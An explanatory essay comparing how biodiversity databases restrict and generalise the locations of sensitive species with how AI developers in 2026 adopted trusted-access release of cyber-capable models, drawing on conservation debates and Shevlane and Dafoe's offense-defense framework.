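# Restricted species-location data as a model for controlling access to dangerous AI capabilities

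## Background: restricted species locations and restricted AI capabilities

Biodiversity databases record where animals and plants live. For some species, an exact location would help a poacher or collector as much as a biologist, so the organisations that hold these records commonly publish a blurred location and share the precise one only with people they have approved. During 2026, two AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, adopted a similar arrangement for some of their models' capabilities. The general public gets a version with safeguards against misuse in fields such as cybersecurity, and vetted users get a version with fewer safeguards. The species arrangement is more than a decade older, and its rules are public and fairly detailed.

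### Occurrence records and the bodies that pool them

The basic unit of species-location data is the occurrence record, which is evidence that a species was at a given place on a given date. *Primary biodiversity data*, a training page from the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), describes sources ranging from an eighteenth-century museum specimen to a geotagged phone photograph taken by an amateur naturalist last week.

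Birdwatchers supply more of these records than anyone else, at least in Australia. The Atlas of Living Australia, a national database, held 150,966,067 records at the end of June 2025, according to its *Year in Review 2024–25* (2025). About a third of them, 50.5 million, came from eBird Australia, where birdwatchers log what they see. BirdLife Australia, a conservation charity, supplied another 15.1 million, and the state databases of New South Wales and Victoria together supplied 24.4 million. The two big networks of scientific collections, one for herbaria and one for zoological museums, account for roughly 8 per cent. iNaturalist Australia, where anyone can post a sighting, takes in more than 10,000 new records a day.

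A data custodian is whoever holds the original records and decides who may see them. The Atlas of Living Australia is mainly an aggregator and, according to its help pages, relies on custodians to share their data. GBIF does the same job for the whole world. According to GBIF, a panel of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, recommended such a body in 1999, governments founded it in 2001, and a secretariat in Copenhagen coordinates it. Contributors can pool their records because they use common data standards, chiefly Darwin Core, which let a herbarium sheet and a phone photograph become rows in the same table. GBIF Sweden's *International Day for Biological Diversity* gives a total of over 3.1 billion records, and one of GBIF's country reports puts the number added during 2025 at 613.6 million.

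Species records are open by default, and about 99.3 per cent of those in the Atlas carry Creative Commons licences, which set standard terms for reuse. Yet the Australian Research Data Commons (ARDC) reports that about 45 per cent of Australia's biodiversity data is withheld or restricted. The two figures probably measure different things, since the Atlas's total excludes records that custodians never share. The 45 per cent is also not a measure of poaching risk, because ARDC lists other reasons for restriction, including personal privacy, Indigenous communities' authority over their own data, confidentiality agreements and biosecurity.

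Restricting access to species locations can also encourage people to share them. Golo Maurer, who leads BirdLife Australia's citizen science programme, told ARDC that the charity's restricted-access policy gives contributors confidence that sharing a sighting will not put the species at risk. Without such an assurance, a volunteer who finds a rare parrot's nest has good reason to tell nobody. An AI developer makes the capabilities it restricts, so it has no comparable group of contributors to reassure.

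### From classification to release

A sensitive species is one that could be harmed if its location became known. Many threatened species are not sensitive in this sense. Some are in more danger from people who destroy a site without knowing what lives there than from people who come looking, so making their locations public helps protect them. This point comes from the Australian botanist Arthur Chapman, whose *Current Best Practices for Generalizing Sensitive Species Occurrence Data* (2020) is the fullest public account of how restriction works. It revises a 2008 guide that grew out of a survey and workshops GBIF began in 2006. GBIF described the aim as making records "as available as possible and as protected as necessary".

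Reduced to essentials, the procedure has four steps.

1. The custodian classifies the record. It asks whether people harm the species, whether the species is vulnerable to that harm, and whether releasing the data would make the harm more likely. The answers decide whether the record is sensitive and, if so, how sensitive.
2. The custodian publishes a coarse version. For a highly sensitive species it rounds the coordinates to 0.1 degree, or about 10 kilometres; for less sensitive ones it rounds them more finely, and for a few extreme cases it gives no coordinates at all. This is generalisation. The custodian alters only the copy that it distributes and leaves the stored record as it was.
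3. Someone who needs more detail asks for it. This requester might be a researcher, a government agency or a consultant assessing a building site. The request goes to the custodian, because GBIF does not verify or authorise users itself.
4. If the custodian agrees, it releases finer data under conditions, normally in a written licence. The recipient must keep the information confidential.

Some custodians do the reverse of step two, according to *A decision tree for assessing the risks and benefits of publishing biodiversity data* (Tulloch, Auerbach, Avery-Gomm and colleagues, 2018). They publish the precise location and disguise the species, giving only its genus or family or the word "restricted". Both approaches produce tiered access, in which different groups see different levels of detail.

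Chapman adds two provisos to keep the system from leading to general secrecy. The presumption should remain in favour of release, and every decision to restrict data should include the reasons and a review date. He would also have custodians reconsider whether the data still needs protection each time someone requests it, which would make step three partly a check on step one.

### How developers release an AI model

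A trained AI model consists mostly of its weights, often many billions of numbers that training has adjusted until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge, so the developer's main choice in releasing a model is whether to distribute the weights.

In an open-weight release, the developer posts the model's weights, and anyone may download, modify and share them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), a survey of ways to stop or slow risky AI work, observes that preventing the use of powerful weights becomes very hard once they reach the public or a malicious group. Custodians of species data face the same problem, because a precise coordinate cannot be made secret again after it becomes public.

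Most of the best-known AI models are offered through hosted access, meaning that the weights stay on computers the developer controls, and users send requests and get answers back. Data can be hosted too. ARDC describes a password-protected environment, built for Australia's restricted species records, in which users can view and query the data but cannot download it. Hosting lets the owner of a model or dataset monitor how people use it and cut off their access.

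Under trusted access, the developer opens a model, or some of its capabilities, only to people or organisations it has vetted. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of release policies, states that controlled access can preserve the provider's ability to monitor use and withdraw the model, but may concentrate access among a few users, expose users' requests to the provider, and exclude people through price or eligibility rules.

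Vetting and hosting usually go together now, but they don't have to. In 2019 a team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news so that others could study how to detect it. For several months researchers could email the team to get the larger version's weights, and then the team published them for everyone. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) includes this case. Of the AI releases described here, it is the most similar to a request for species data, where the custodian decides whether to give a copy to the person asking.

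Vetting users of hosted models was proposed before there was much need for it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) proposed that providers offer dangerous capabilities only through cloud services and only after "know your customer" screening, the kind of identity check that banks run. By early 2026, models were capable enough to create that need. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) explained that models had gone from completing a few lines of code to working on their own for hours or even days, which made them much more useful to people who defend or attack computer systems.

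OpenAI also gave a reason why refusing dangerous requests would not be enough. A request to find the vulnerabilities in a piece of code could come from its owner, who wants to fix them, or from an intruder, and the words may be identical. In that case a model cannot refuse the intruder without also obstructing the owner, so the developer has to learn something about the person making the request. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the change two months later as a shift from limiting what models do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

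Anthropic started with tighter restrictions before it adopted vetting. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the company gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a consortium of technology companies but not to the public. Anthropic said it first needed better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs, in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison on his weblog. Willison, who was not among the trusted users, thought the delay a reasonable trade-off. Anthropic released a public version with such safeguards in June. By November it offered two versions, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model, with Fable safeguarded and open to all users and Mythos available to organisations that apply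 for it.

That pairing looks much like a species database, with one original, a reduced version for the public, and a fuller version for approved requesters.

### Where the comparison comes from

Conservation biologists have for some time borrowed ideas from fields whose research can be dangerous. In *Do not publish*, Lindenmayer and Scheele (2017) argued in *Science* that their field now faced the "dual use research dilemma", in which the same research can do significant good and significant harm. They took the phrase from Silvan Schweber's *In the Shadow of the Bomb*, a book about physicists and nuclear weapons, and compared the locations of rare species with research on what makes pathogens virulent.

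They thought restricting information was easier in conservation than in pathogen research. A paper on a rare lizard can usually leave out where the lizard lives and still be sound, repeatable science, whereas withholding the methods of a virulence experiment may delay work that would save lives. Chapman's guide partly supports them, since it says that data rounded to a standard grid remains usable for most users. The AI capabilities look closer to the pathogen case, because few readers of a species map need the exact coordinates, but a great many programmers have an honest reason to look for flaws in code. Restriction therefore hinders more useful work, and a developer should expect far more legitimate requests than a herbarium does.

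AI researchers have looked mostly to computer security for precedents. When OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, it described the staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the security profession's term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Shevlane and Dafoe objected that the habit of disclosure suits software because a flaw can often be patched quickly, and there is no such assurance with AI. They urged the field to consider "a broad set of adjacent fields", and their own contrasts included pathogens, drones and the master-key locks of apartment buildings. *A Framework for Ethical AI at the United Nations* (2021) discussed secrecy using similar precedents from IT security, synthetic biology and nuclear physics. It also gave the counterargument that keeping powerful technology in a few hands creates an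 imbalance and invites abuse of its own.

Wildlife is missing from those lists, but some sources connect the two subjects. The Turing Way, an online handbook for researchers, classes both the locations of endangered species and data about dangerous organisms as sensitive biological data. The connection is closer in *OCELOT* (2026), an AI system that uses satellite data to predict where species live. Its ethics statement describes high-resolution predictions as a dual-use risk because they could help poachers find endangered species. For protection, the statement relies on GBIF, which generalises (blurs) the locations in sensitive records before the system learns from them. The developers plan to release the system's weights, and the statement names no other protection that would apply after release.

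Nobody appears to have proposed the species-data system as a model for releasing AI, so the comparison has to draw on two literatures that developed separately. Much of the comparison is straightforward. The AI developer is like the data custodian, the safeguarded public model is like the rounded coordinate, and applying to a verification programme is like requesting finer data.

Chapman reports that experts whom GBIF consulted saw little technical difficulty in building a log-in system. They found that the main issue was deciding who is a bona fide user, and his guide leaves that open. Approved users also receive different things in the two fields. A successful requester for species data has typically received a file, which can be copied, lost or leaked long after the decision to release it. A vetted user of Mythos receives permission to use a model that stays with its owner, who can end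 that permission. How far the older system can guide the newer one depends on who gets approved and what they receive.

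## When withholding information prevents harm

Vetting requesters and guarding what they receive is worth the work only if secrecy prevents harm. In 2017, conservation biologists debated in *Science* whether it does, arguing mostly from individual cases. In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe published a framework for AI research that also helps explain why secrecy protects some species but not others.

### "Do not publish" and the replies

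Lindenmayer and Scheele started the argument by asking biologists to "unlearn" part of a publishing culture more than 400 years old. Their leading example was *Goniurosaurus luii*, the Chinese cave gecko. Scientists described it in the early 2000s, and dealers were selling it soon afterwards. Google suggested adding "for sale" when anyone began typing its name, and they reported in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, that it sold for US$150, including delivery. They wrote that poachers had targeted more than 20 newly described reptile species, sometimes within months of the description.

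Their other example came from their fieldwork on Australian farms. Their research permits required them to upload records of the endangered pink-tailed worm-lizard to open government databases. Soon afterwards, farmers began finding trespassers who had searched those databases for the lizard and who damaged the rocky outcrops where it lives. The research also suffered, because it depended on farmers letting scientists onto their land, and the trespassing put years of goodwill at risk.

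Lindenmayer and Scheele thought withholding the location might be the only option for a species as valuable as the gecko, since better laws and policing had had limited success. For less valuable species, they accepted publishing a vague location or an exact one. They wanted authors to decide because authors could start at once, whereas journals and databases had different rules and enforced them unevenly. They expected the question to arise for only a few species, because poachers mostly want attractive animals that sell.

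In July 2017 Andrew Lowe of the University of Adelaide and many colleagues answered with a letter to *Science* titled *Publish openly but responsibly*. Lowe and three co-authors explained their position in an article republished by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They accepted that poachers who read journals might have wiped out the gecko where it was discovered. But they saw little evidence that withholding locations from publication would stop a determined collector, who can also learn them from trade websites, pet and naturalist clubs, social media and the press.

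Lowe's group argued that threatened species usually suffer from too little information. More than 150 species in New South Wales had missed out on conservation funding because nobody had enough data on their numbers and locations. The group wanted scientists to deposit exact locations in secure databases, which it credited with protecting hundreds of collectable species, including the Wollemi pine, a rare Australian tree. Several of the letter's signatories worked for these databases, so they knew the safeguards well but were also defending their own work.

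Lindenmayer did not think the safeguards worked. In TERN's *Responsible data publishing* (2017), a newsletter article from an Australian research network that runs one of the databases, he said his daughter had taken about half an hour to find locations for almost 30 of the country's most poachable species. That counts against the databases, but it also weakens the case for withholding locations from journals, because leaving a location out of a paper does little to stop a poacher who can look up the species in a public atlas.

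Both camps wanted to keep exact locations from poachers, and they differed mainly over whether a scientist could trust a database with those locations. Glenn Ehmke of BirdLife Australia wrote for both sides. He co-wrote a response to *Publish openly but responsibly* with Lindenmayer and Scheele, and a year later he co-wrote *A decision tree for assessing the risks and benefits*, which argues for more sharing.

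### What poachers have used

Ayesha Tulloch, who led the decision-tree paper, and her colleagues searched the scientific literature in August 2017 for direct evidence that publishing data had harmed a population. They called much of the evidence anecdotal. They cited local extinctions of newly discovered reptiles linked to the pet trade, and poachers who used published data to collect thousands of South African succulents for the plant trade. They found no published study linking data publication to harm from traditional medicine or food harvesting.

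Some of the harm on their list did not involve poachers. After someone shared the breeding site of a pair of painted snipe, a wading bird, wildlife enthusiasts disturbed the birds until they abandoned the nest. When a government report mapped rare and threatened ecological communities in Queensland, landholders panicked and cleared vegetation, apparently to pre-empt any protection.

Direct evidence would be scarce even if the problem were large, because poachers seldom explain how they found a site. The cause is also unclear in the gecko's case, because collectors learn from a scientific description both that a new animal exists and where it lives. News that it exists can create demand even if the paper gives no coordinates.

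Trade records suggest that only a minority of traded reptile species go on sale soon after they are described. *Thousands of reptile species threatened by under-regulated global trade* (2020) counted 2,437 reptile species described after 1999 and found 133 of them, or 5.5 per cent, on sale. The true number is probably higher, because dealers keep selling newly separated species under their old names. The 92 species with a known first year on the market appeared there about eight years after description on average, though 11 were on sale by the year after description. These delays can't show whether a poacher used the published location, but an average of eight years leaves plenty of time for the information to spread in other ways.

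Two cases come closer to a test, because the scientists deliberately withheld the location. In 2009 Tim Davenport of the Wildlife Conservation Society discovered a colourful snake, Matilda's horned viper, in one small Tanzanian forest. He described it in 2011 without saying where the forest was. According to Trellis' *The dark side of digitally tracking endangered species*, every advertisement he followed up for the viper actually offered a similar, common species.

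The earless monitor lizard of Borneo fared worse than the viper. A conservation biologist reporting a new population left its location vague, but the lizard was turning up outside the island within a year, according to Serpent Research's *Call to keep secrets on rare species draws reluctant support* (2017). Collectors may have had other ways of finding the monitor because, unlike the viper, it was already known to science.

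The clearest evidence that poachers use published data comes from an arrest in South Africa. In July 2015 a ranger at the Knersvlakte, a gravel plain with about 190 plant species found nowhere else, stopped a Spanish couple and found 49 succulents in their backpacks. Their guesthouse room held more than 2,000. Trellis reports that they were carrying journal articles describing new species, pages from an online archive of museum specimens, material from a citizen-science website, and hundreds of apparently downloaded GPS points for rare plants. Twenty years earlier, gathering that much detail would have taken dozens of long field trips. The couple paid a $160,000 fine, about twice the estimated value of the plants found with them.

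A decade later, *Losing ground* (Viljoen-Castlemaine and Kohler, 2025), a policy brief on South Africa's illegal plant trade, reported that traffickers used to take precise locations from scientific articles and iNaturalist, but that these sources now usually obscure them. Police have seized phones showing that poachers navigate by GPS pins and satellite images. Traffickers also identify sites by comparing location tags and recognisable landscapes in social media posts with citizen-science records. The local recruits who dig up the plants don't need to know beforehand where they grow, because buyers or their middlemen send them photographs and locations, according to National Geographic's *These tiny succulents are under siege from international crime rings*.

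Poachers found *Clivia mirabilis*, a lily that grows only in and around one South African nature reserve, even though its coordinates were obscured. It first appeared among seized plants in late 2023. By August 2025 poachers had taken an estimated 15,502 plants, and more than half of the surveyed population disappeared in one year. Rounding coordinates does little to protect a plant when the reserve's name is enough to start a search. Nobody knows how much faster the plants would have disappeared if their exact coordinates had been online.

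Software may make secrecy harder still. Fox, Di Minin and colleagues, in *Balancing Accessibility and Security*, warn that AI can identify species in photographs posted online, and that free tools can then collect the photographs' locations almost as soon as they appear. They are concerned that poachers could do this, but describe no case of it. Secrecy can also reduce the supply of a species while raising the reward for anyone who finds the animals anyway. *The Rush for the Rare*, a study of the European trade in reptiles and amphibians, lists missing locality information among the reasons some species rarely reach the market, and notes that certain buyers pay high prices for such animals.

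### Species that gained from openness

Tulloch and her colleagues thought the debate had focused on the risks of publishing and neglected the harm that withholding data can do. Their best-known counterexample is the coelacanth, an ancient fish that divers found off South Africa in 2000. Collectors might pay well for one, but it lives in deep caves, and accidental capture by fishing crews is a much greater danger. Scientists made its locations public, and the publicity helped bring about new marine protected areas, fishing rules and a research programme with more than US$6 million in government funding. This evidence is fairly anecdotal too, since the account rests on a personal communication from a South African research institute.

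The bird reassessments are firmer evidence because they cover many species at once. Researchers who re-examined the extinction risk of birds native to Bolivia and Australia relied on locations that others had shared in databases and papers. Without that data, the status of up to two-thirds of the species would have remained uncertain. Tulloch gives another example on WILDLABS, a conservation technology forum. Shorebirds that migrate between East Asia and Australia gained international protection after birdwatchers' surveys and satellite tracking showed where they feed and rest, often on coasts that developers were reclaiming from the sea.

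In these cases the main danger came from fishing nets, construction or neglect. Trawler crews don't use a species database to find coelacanths, so hiding the records would not have hindered the people doing the damage, and it would have deprived regulators and conservation groups of information they needed. The main danger to the gecko and the succulents came from people who could use location records to find them, so withholding those records could protect them. Most species face some of both dangers, and *Incorporating citizen science into IUCN Red List assessments* (2024) describes the arguments over managing the risk as still unresolved.

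### Who gains most from a publication

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether publishing knowledge helps the people who would misuse it more than the people who would stop them. They leave out the wider benefits of open science, which a publisher has to weigh separately.

"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" begins with counterfactual possession, the chance that a would-be attacker would get the knowledge even if its holder withheld it. Attackers may discover it for themselves or learn it from each other. If they would almost certainly get it anyway, withholding it achieves little.

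To use published research, attackers also have to find it, understand it, and have whatever else the attack requires. A publication may contain everything they need, or it may supply only a small part of a project that also takes money, equipment and years of training. Defensive knowledge can also help attackers, since the design of a system for detecting attacks may show how to evade it.

It follows that publication does most for attackers in the middle, who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone" and draw it as a curve. A simple product has the same shape:

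added danger = (1 − chance of getting it anyway) × chance of being able to use it × harm done

Some invented numbers illustrate the calculation, with the harm set at 1 in each case. A novice who would never discover a technique without publication, and has a 1 per cent chance of using it successfully, scores 0.01. A trained person with a 10 per cent chance of getting it without publication and a 50 per cent chance of using it successfully scores 0.45. A state laboratory with a 95 per cent chance of getting it without publication, and certain to be able to use it, scores 0.05. Publication therefore adds nine times as much danger through the trained person as through the laboratory, even though the laboratory is more capable.

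What someone publishes determines which attackers it helps. An insight that only a few of the world's best scientists could reach will help even very capable attackers. A ready-made program for exploiting a software flaw will help people with hardly any skill. A model's weights are most useful to those who couldn't afford to train the model themselves. A developer can therefore make different decisions about whether to release a paper, its code and the weights.

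The same questions apply to defenders, who may also already have the knowledge or be unable to use it. Much also depends on whether an effective defence exists and how hard it is to put in place. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. Publishing the method warned building owners, but few could act on the warning cheaply, because the only complete remedy was to replace a building's whole system of locks. Nuclear weapons are a clearer case, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

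### An orchid, a software flaw and a pathogen

Publishing the location of a newly found orchid that grows on one hillside would help almost anyone who wanted to steal it, since a thief needs only the coordinates, a car and a trowel. If only the botanist and the landowner know the site, few thieves would find it. Fencing or guarding the orchids requires knowing where they are, but the botanist can tell the landowner and the parks agency privately, so secrecy does little to hinder protection. If the main danger is road building, though, protecting the orchids depends on telling people where they are.

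The Knersvlakte couple were in the middle range that Shevlane and Dafoe describe. They knew enough botany to use the literature but hadn't spent a career finding the plants in the field. The *Clivia* trade shows how attackers can widen that range by working together. The buyer supplies the location and the recruit supplies the labour, so neither needs the other's abilities.

The answers to the same questions support disclosing a flaw in widely used software once its maker has been warned privately. Software flaws are plentiful and easier to find than scientific discoveries, so someone else may well find the same one. A patch fixes the flaw completely, and much software updates itself.

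Knowledge of how to design a pathogen is harder to defend against. Few people could work it out alone, and using it takes laboratory skill and equipment, so the attackers who gain most are trained biologists who lack some part of the method. Some viruses are very difficult to vaccinate against, and Shevlane and Dafoe cite HIV, which still had no vaccine when they wrote. If researchers could develop a treatment reasonably quickly, publication might still favour defence, but without one it mostly helps the attacker. An AI model that could coach a user through the laboratory work would supply some of the missing skill as well as the knowledge, which would make attacks possible for less capable people.

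In 2020 Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason was that misuse of AI exploits social habits, which nobody can patch. Criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and people can't just stop trusting familiar voices. Developers now restrict cyber capabilities that could do much of their damage by exploiting flaws in code, which can be patched. By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, defence is therefore more promising there than against fake voices and text.

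### Whether attackers would get it anyway

A custodian of species records often doesn't hold the only copy. Plant collectors commonly gather several specimens at once. Chapman puts the usual number at four to six but cites examples of more than 80. Collectors send the duplicates to institutions around the world, along with the location where they found the plant, often before anyone has classed the species as sensitive. One herbarium may then blur the location in its record while another, in a country where the plant is unknown or even a weed, publishes it in full. As of 2020, no worldwide system existed for matching duplicates, so the first herbarium might never find out.

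One entomologist told Chapman that professional collectors and amateur groups often know more than scientists about where rare species live. The aquarium trade often brings new species of coral-reef fish to scientists' attention. If a biologist then leaves the location out of the description, this hides it from other people but not from those already selling the fish.

Chapman's guide therefore tells custodians to ask whether the information is already public or known to those likely to do harm. If it is readily available elsewhere, it cannot count as sensitive. Shevlane and Dafoe are warier of this reasoning because researchers often say that another group will soon publish the same thing, or that their own paper adds little to the existing literature, and if everyone reasons that way, nobody holds anything back. Shevlane and Dafoe want each researcher to ask "what decision would I want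 rolled out across the whole field?"

Chapman's rule makes sense for a coordinate already on the open web, because blurring one more copy changes nothing. The field-wide question is better when other holders still have a choice, as when six herbaria hold duplicates of the same unpublished orchid or several AI companies have similar models. Restraint by one holder protects very little unless the others join in.

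AI developers met this problem early. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that the decision was futile. The equivalent today is an open-weight model that catches up with the restricted one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The gap looked wider in cybersecurity, where the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

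Epoch AI published its estimate before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so the cyber gap may have narrowed since. Raschka compared open models with closed ones that anyone could use, and a developer's restricted version may be further ahead. Benchmark scores are also only a rough guide to how much a model would help a criminal. Still, a developer that restricts a cyber capability should probably expect a comparable one to be freely available within a year.

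Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, may close part of the gap. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported that month in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Sources disagree about how much distillation contributes. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters quoted a US official who said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

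Distillation has no close parallel in a herbarium. A developer can keep a model's weights perfectly secure and still pass on some of the model's ability through the answers it sells. Refusing dangerous requests from the public keeps those answers out of a rival's training data, but the rival can still learn general skill in programming or biology from harmless answers.

Secrecy can also last longer for a species' location than for an AI capability. The viper's forest seems to have stayed secret for years after the species was described, and there was no guarantee that a collector would ever find it. An AI capability gets easier to reproduce as other developers improve their models, so withholding it mostly delays others from acquiring it.

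### What a delay of a few months is worth

The value of a delay depends on how long the defence takes to prepare. Suppose that attackers will get a capability after six months whatever its developer does, and that defenders can start work immediately under a restricted release. The table compares how long attackers would have the capability before the defence is ready.

| Time the defence takes | Exposure with immediate public release | Exposure with a six-month restriction | Reduction |
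|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | None | All of it |
| 12 months | 12 months | 6 months | Half |
| 5 years | 60 months | 54 months | One tenth |
| No defence exists | Never ends | Starts six months later, never ends | Six months |

The night parrot, an Australian bird that had eluded searchers for about a century, is a good example of secrecy lasting long enough for a government to put a defence in place. Nobody knew of a living population until 2013, and its discoverers shared the location with only a few officials, researchers and conservation professionals. In 2016 the Queensland government made the site an exclusion zone, where unlawful entry is punishable by prison. Researchers then released a recording of the bird's call and details of its preferred habitat, and people using the recording found at least three more populations. Releasing this information did more for the species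 than continued secrecy could have done.

For software, a lead of six months may be enough too. If makers can patch a flaw within weeks, defenders who get the stronger model first can look for flaws, fix them and distribute the fixes before attackers have an equivalent tool. They have to fix many flaws, though, because an attacker who gets the model later can search for any they missed. Equipment that doesn't update itself is a worse problem, because its owners may leave it unpatched for years. The third row of the table describes their situation better than the first.

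The calculation also assumes that the restriction doesn't delay defenders. If a hospital's security team waits two months for approval, it has four of the six months left. If it waits more than six, the restriction does that hospital more harm than good, because attackers will get a comparable tool first. Lowe made a similar complaint about the 150 unfunded species, arguing that secrecy can deprive the people trying to help.

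Where no defence exists, a short restriction only postpones the danger. Suppose the chance of a pathogen attack, once the capability is freely available, were a steady 1 per cent a year. A six-month delay would then avert about half a percentage point of risk in total. For an attack that could kill millions, that would justify considerable inconvenience, but the yearly risk afterwards would still be 1 per cent. A longer delay would require other developers, including those that release weights, to hold back the same capability. Raschka's and Epoch AI's estimates cover overall performance and cybersecurity, so neither shows how long a restriction on biological capabilities would last.

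## Deciding what to restrict

Secrecy protects only some things, so data custodians and AI developers need a way to decide what is worth restricting. For species data there are two well-developed procedures, one in Chapman's guide for GBIF and one that Tulloch and colleagues published in 2018. AI developers have begun to write their own rules, but they first have to find out what their models can do, while custodians mostly know what data they hold.

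### GBIF's four-part test

Chapman adapted his questions largely from criteria that agencies in Britain and New South Wales had written. A custodian answers them first about the species and then about the particular data, before deciding what to release.

The custodian first determines whether people do anything that harms the species. If they don't, the species isn't sensitive, though the data may still need protection for some other reason. If they do, the custodian records whether there is evidence of recent harm and whether available data would make more harm likely. A species can be in danger without data making any difference. Chapman's example is a plant susceptible to *Phytophthora*, a disease that forestry vehicles carry on their wheels. The vehicles will drive through whether or not the plant appears on a public map.

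The custodian then considers how vulnerable the species is, because its characteristics affect how much collecting it can withstand. The danger may also be limited to part of the species' range. For example, a plant that collectors dig up on open land may be safe inside a reserve.

The next four questions are about the data itself. Is it detailed enough to let someone do harm? Is it already public, or already known to the people likely to do harm? Would disclosing it damage a relationship that conservation depends on, for example by losing a landowner's trust? Could someone combine it with other public information to work out a sensitive location?

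Finally, the custodian judges whether release would, on balance, increase the risk of harm. The printed question is about *withholding* the information, but both standard answers concern release, so the wording is almost certainly a mistake. If release would increase the risk, the custodian starts with the most severe category and works down until one fits.

| Category | Which species | What the public gets | What approved users can get |
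|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distinctive, biologically important and under high threat, so that even a general locality could endanger them | Nothing, or presence in a large region such as a county | Data under strict licence conditions |
| 2 | Highly sensitive | Location to 0.1 degree (about 10 km) | Finer data under licence |
| 3 | Medium to high sensitivity | Location to 0.01 degree (about 1 km) | Finer data under licence |
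| 4 | Low to medium sensitivity | Location to 0.001 degree (about 100 m) | Exact data under licence |
| Not sensitive | All others | Exact data | Exact data |

New South Wales puts the Wollemi pine in its own version of Category 1.

Few of the answers determine the decision by themselves. Most add a standard sentence to the file, such as "There is currently no established evidence of actual harm to the taxon", and the custodian moves on to the next question. Two custodians could therefore give identical answers to every question and still disagree at the balancing stage, but they would have a written set of reasons that someone else could check.

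### Lists and review dates

Working through a dozen questions for every record is slow, so many databases keep a list of sensitive species. Chapman thinks such a list should be much shorter than any list of threatened species, since many threatened species are not sensitive. *Sensitive Species*, from the wildlife photograph platform Wildlife Insights, describes one way to shorten it. The platform starts with the land vertebrates classed as threatened by the IUCN Red List, the standard global assessment of extinction risk, then keeps only those threatened mainly by hunting and poaching. A frog that is dying out because farmers drain its ponds would be left out at this step. The platform also adds species from eBird's list and others that project owners request.

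Custodians tend to restrict too much. Chapman observes that when collectors want a few charismatic cacti or orchids, institutions often treat the whole group as sensitive. He therefore wants a listing to trigger the four-part test, not replace it. A species may be at risk in one country and a weed in another, where people need its exact locations to control it.

Britain's national database uses a quicker method. According to NBN Atlas' *Sensitive species list*, the atlas blurs every record of a listed species to a set resolution, so contributors don't have to assess their own records. This is consistent and saves volunteers a good deal of work, but it also blurs records that need no protection, such as that of an old specimen from a site that is now a car park.

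Chapman wants every restricted record to have a review date, which may be soon if a scientist is only withholding data until a paper is published. Australia's environment department tells custodians to review their datasets every two to five years. In a draft policy, the UK's National Biodiversity Network (NBN) planned to review its criteria every year from 2018 to 2020 and every three years after that. Members could contest a listing by submitting evidence, and a panel of experts would aim to resolve the dispute within 30 days.

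Circumstances can change faster than that. Tulloch and colleagues cite North America's ash trees, which used to be common. In 2017 five of the six most prominent and valuable species entered the Red List as Critically Endangered, because an invasive insect was killing them in huge numbers.

The rule that public information cannot count as sensitive also works as a kind of review, since a leak can suddenly end the need for a restriction. Chapman states the rule without qualification, but a custodian following his questions simply notes that the information is already public and continues. The Australian department is also less strict, considering such data only unlikely to be sensitive. The less strict version makes more sense because information can be more or less public. A location in an out-of-print book is available to anyone who visits the right library, but adding it to a searchable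 map would bring it to far more people.

### Adding the benefits of release

Tulloch and colleagues complained that the 2008 edition of GBIF's protocol did not consider the benefits of publishing data. Chapman's 2020 revision keeps a general presumption in favour of release, but none of its questions is about what release would achieve.

Their alternative is a decision tree, reproduced in the NESP Threatened Species factsheet *Sharing data to save species*. A scientist first asks whether people would want to exploit, visit or persecute the species. If not, the scientist checks whether publishing the data could affect other species, and publishes if it wouldn't. Location data for a fungus that nobody collects may still need careful handling if the fungus lives with a tree that loggers want.

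If people do want the species, the scientist identifies the main threat, which might be the wildlife trade, harvesting for food or medicine, disturbance by visitors, or persecution. The scientist then considers whether sharing locations would make that threat worse. If it would not, perhaps because the site is very hard to reach or already well known, the scientist publishes.

When sharing would make the threat worse, the scientist also considers the benefits of sharing. If existing protection can prevent a decline, the scientist publishes the data. If it can't, the scientist asks whether the data could help reduce the threat. If so, the usual recommendation is to publish the location without the species' name, or to publish a detailed map of suitable habitat. Planners can then see that a site matters, while the public doesn't learn what lives there. If the data would not help, the scientist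 hides both the name and the location when the threat is trade, but needs to hide only the location when the threat is disturbance by visitors.

In Malaysia, tourists who come to see *Rafflesia*, a parasitic plant with very large flowers, threaten its small populations, and no protection is planned. Conservation planners could use the locations to propose new reserves, so Tulloch and colleagues recommend publishing them without naming the species. They would have withheld the night parrot's location in 2013 but published it in 2018, because the exclusion zone was in place by then. They advise scientists who can't tell whether a species is vulnerable to restrict the data until they have better evidence.

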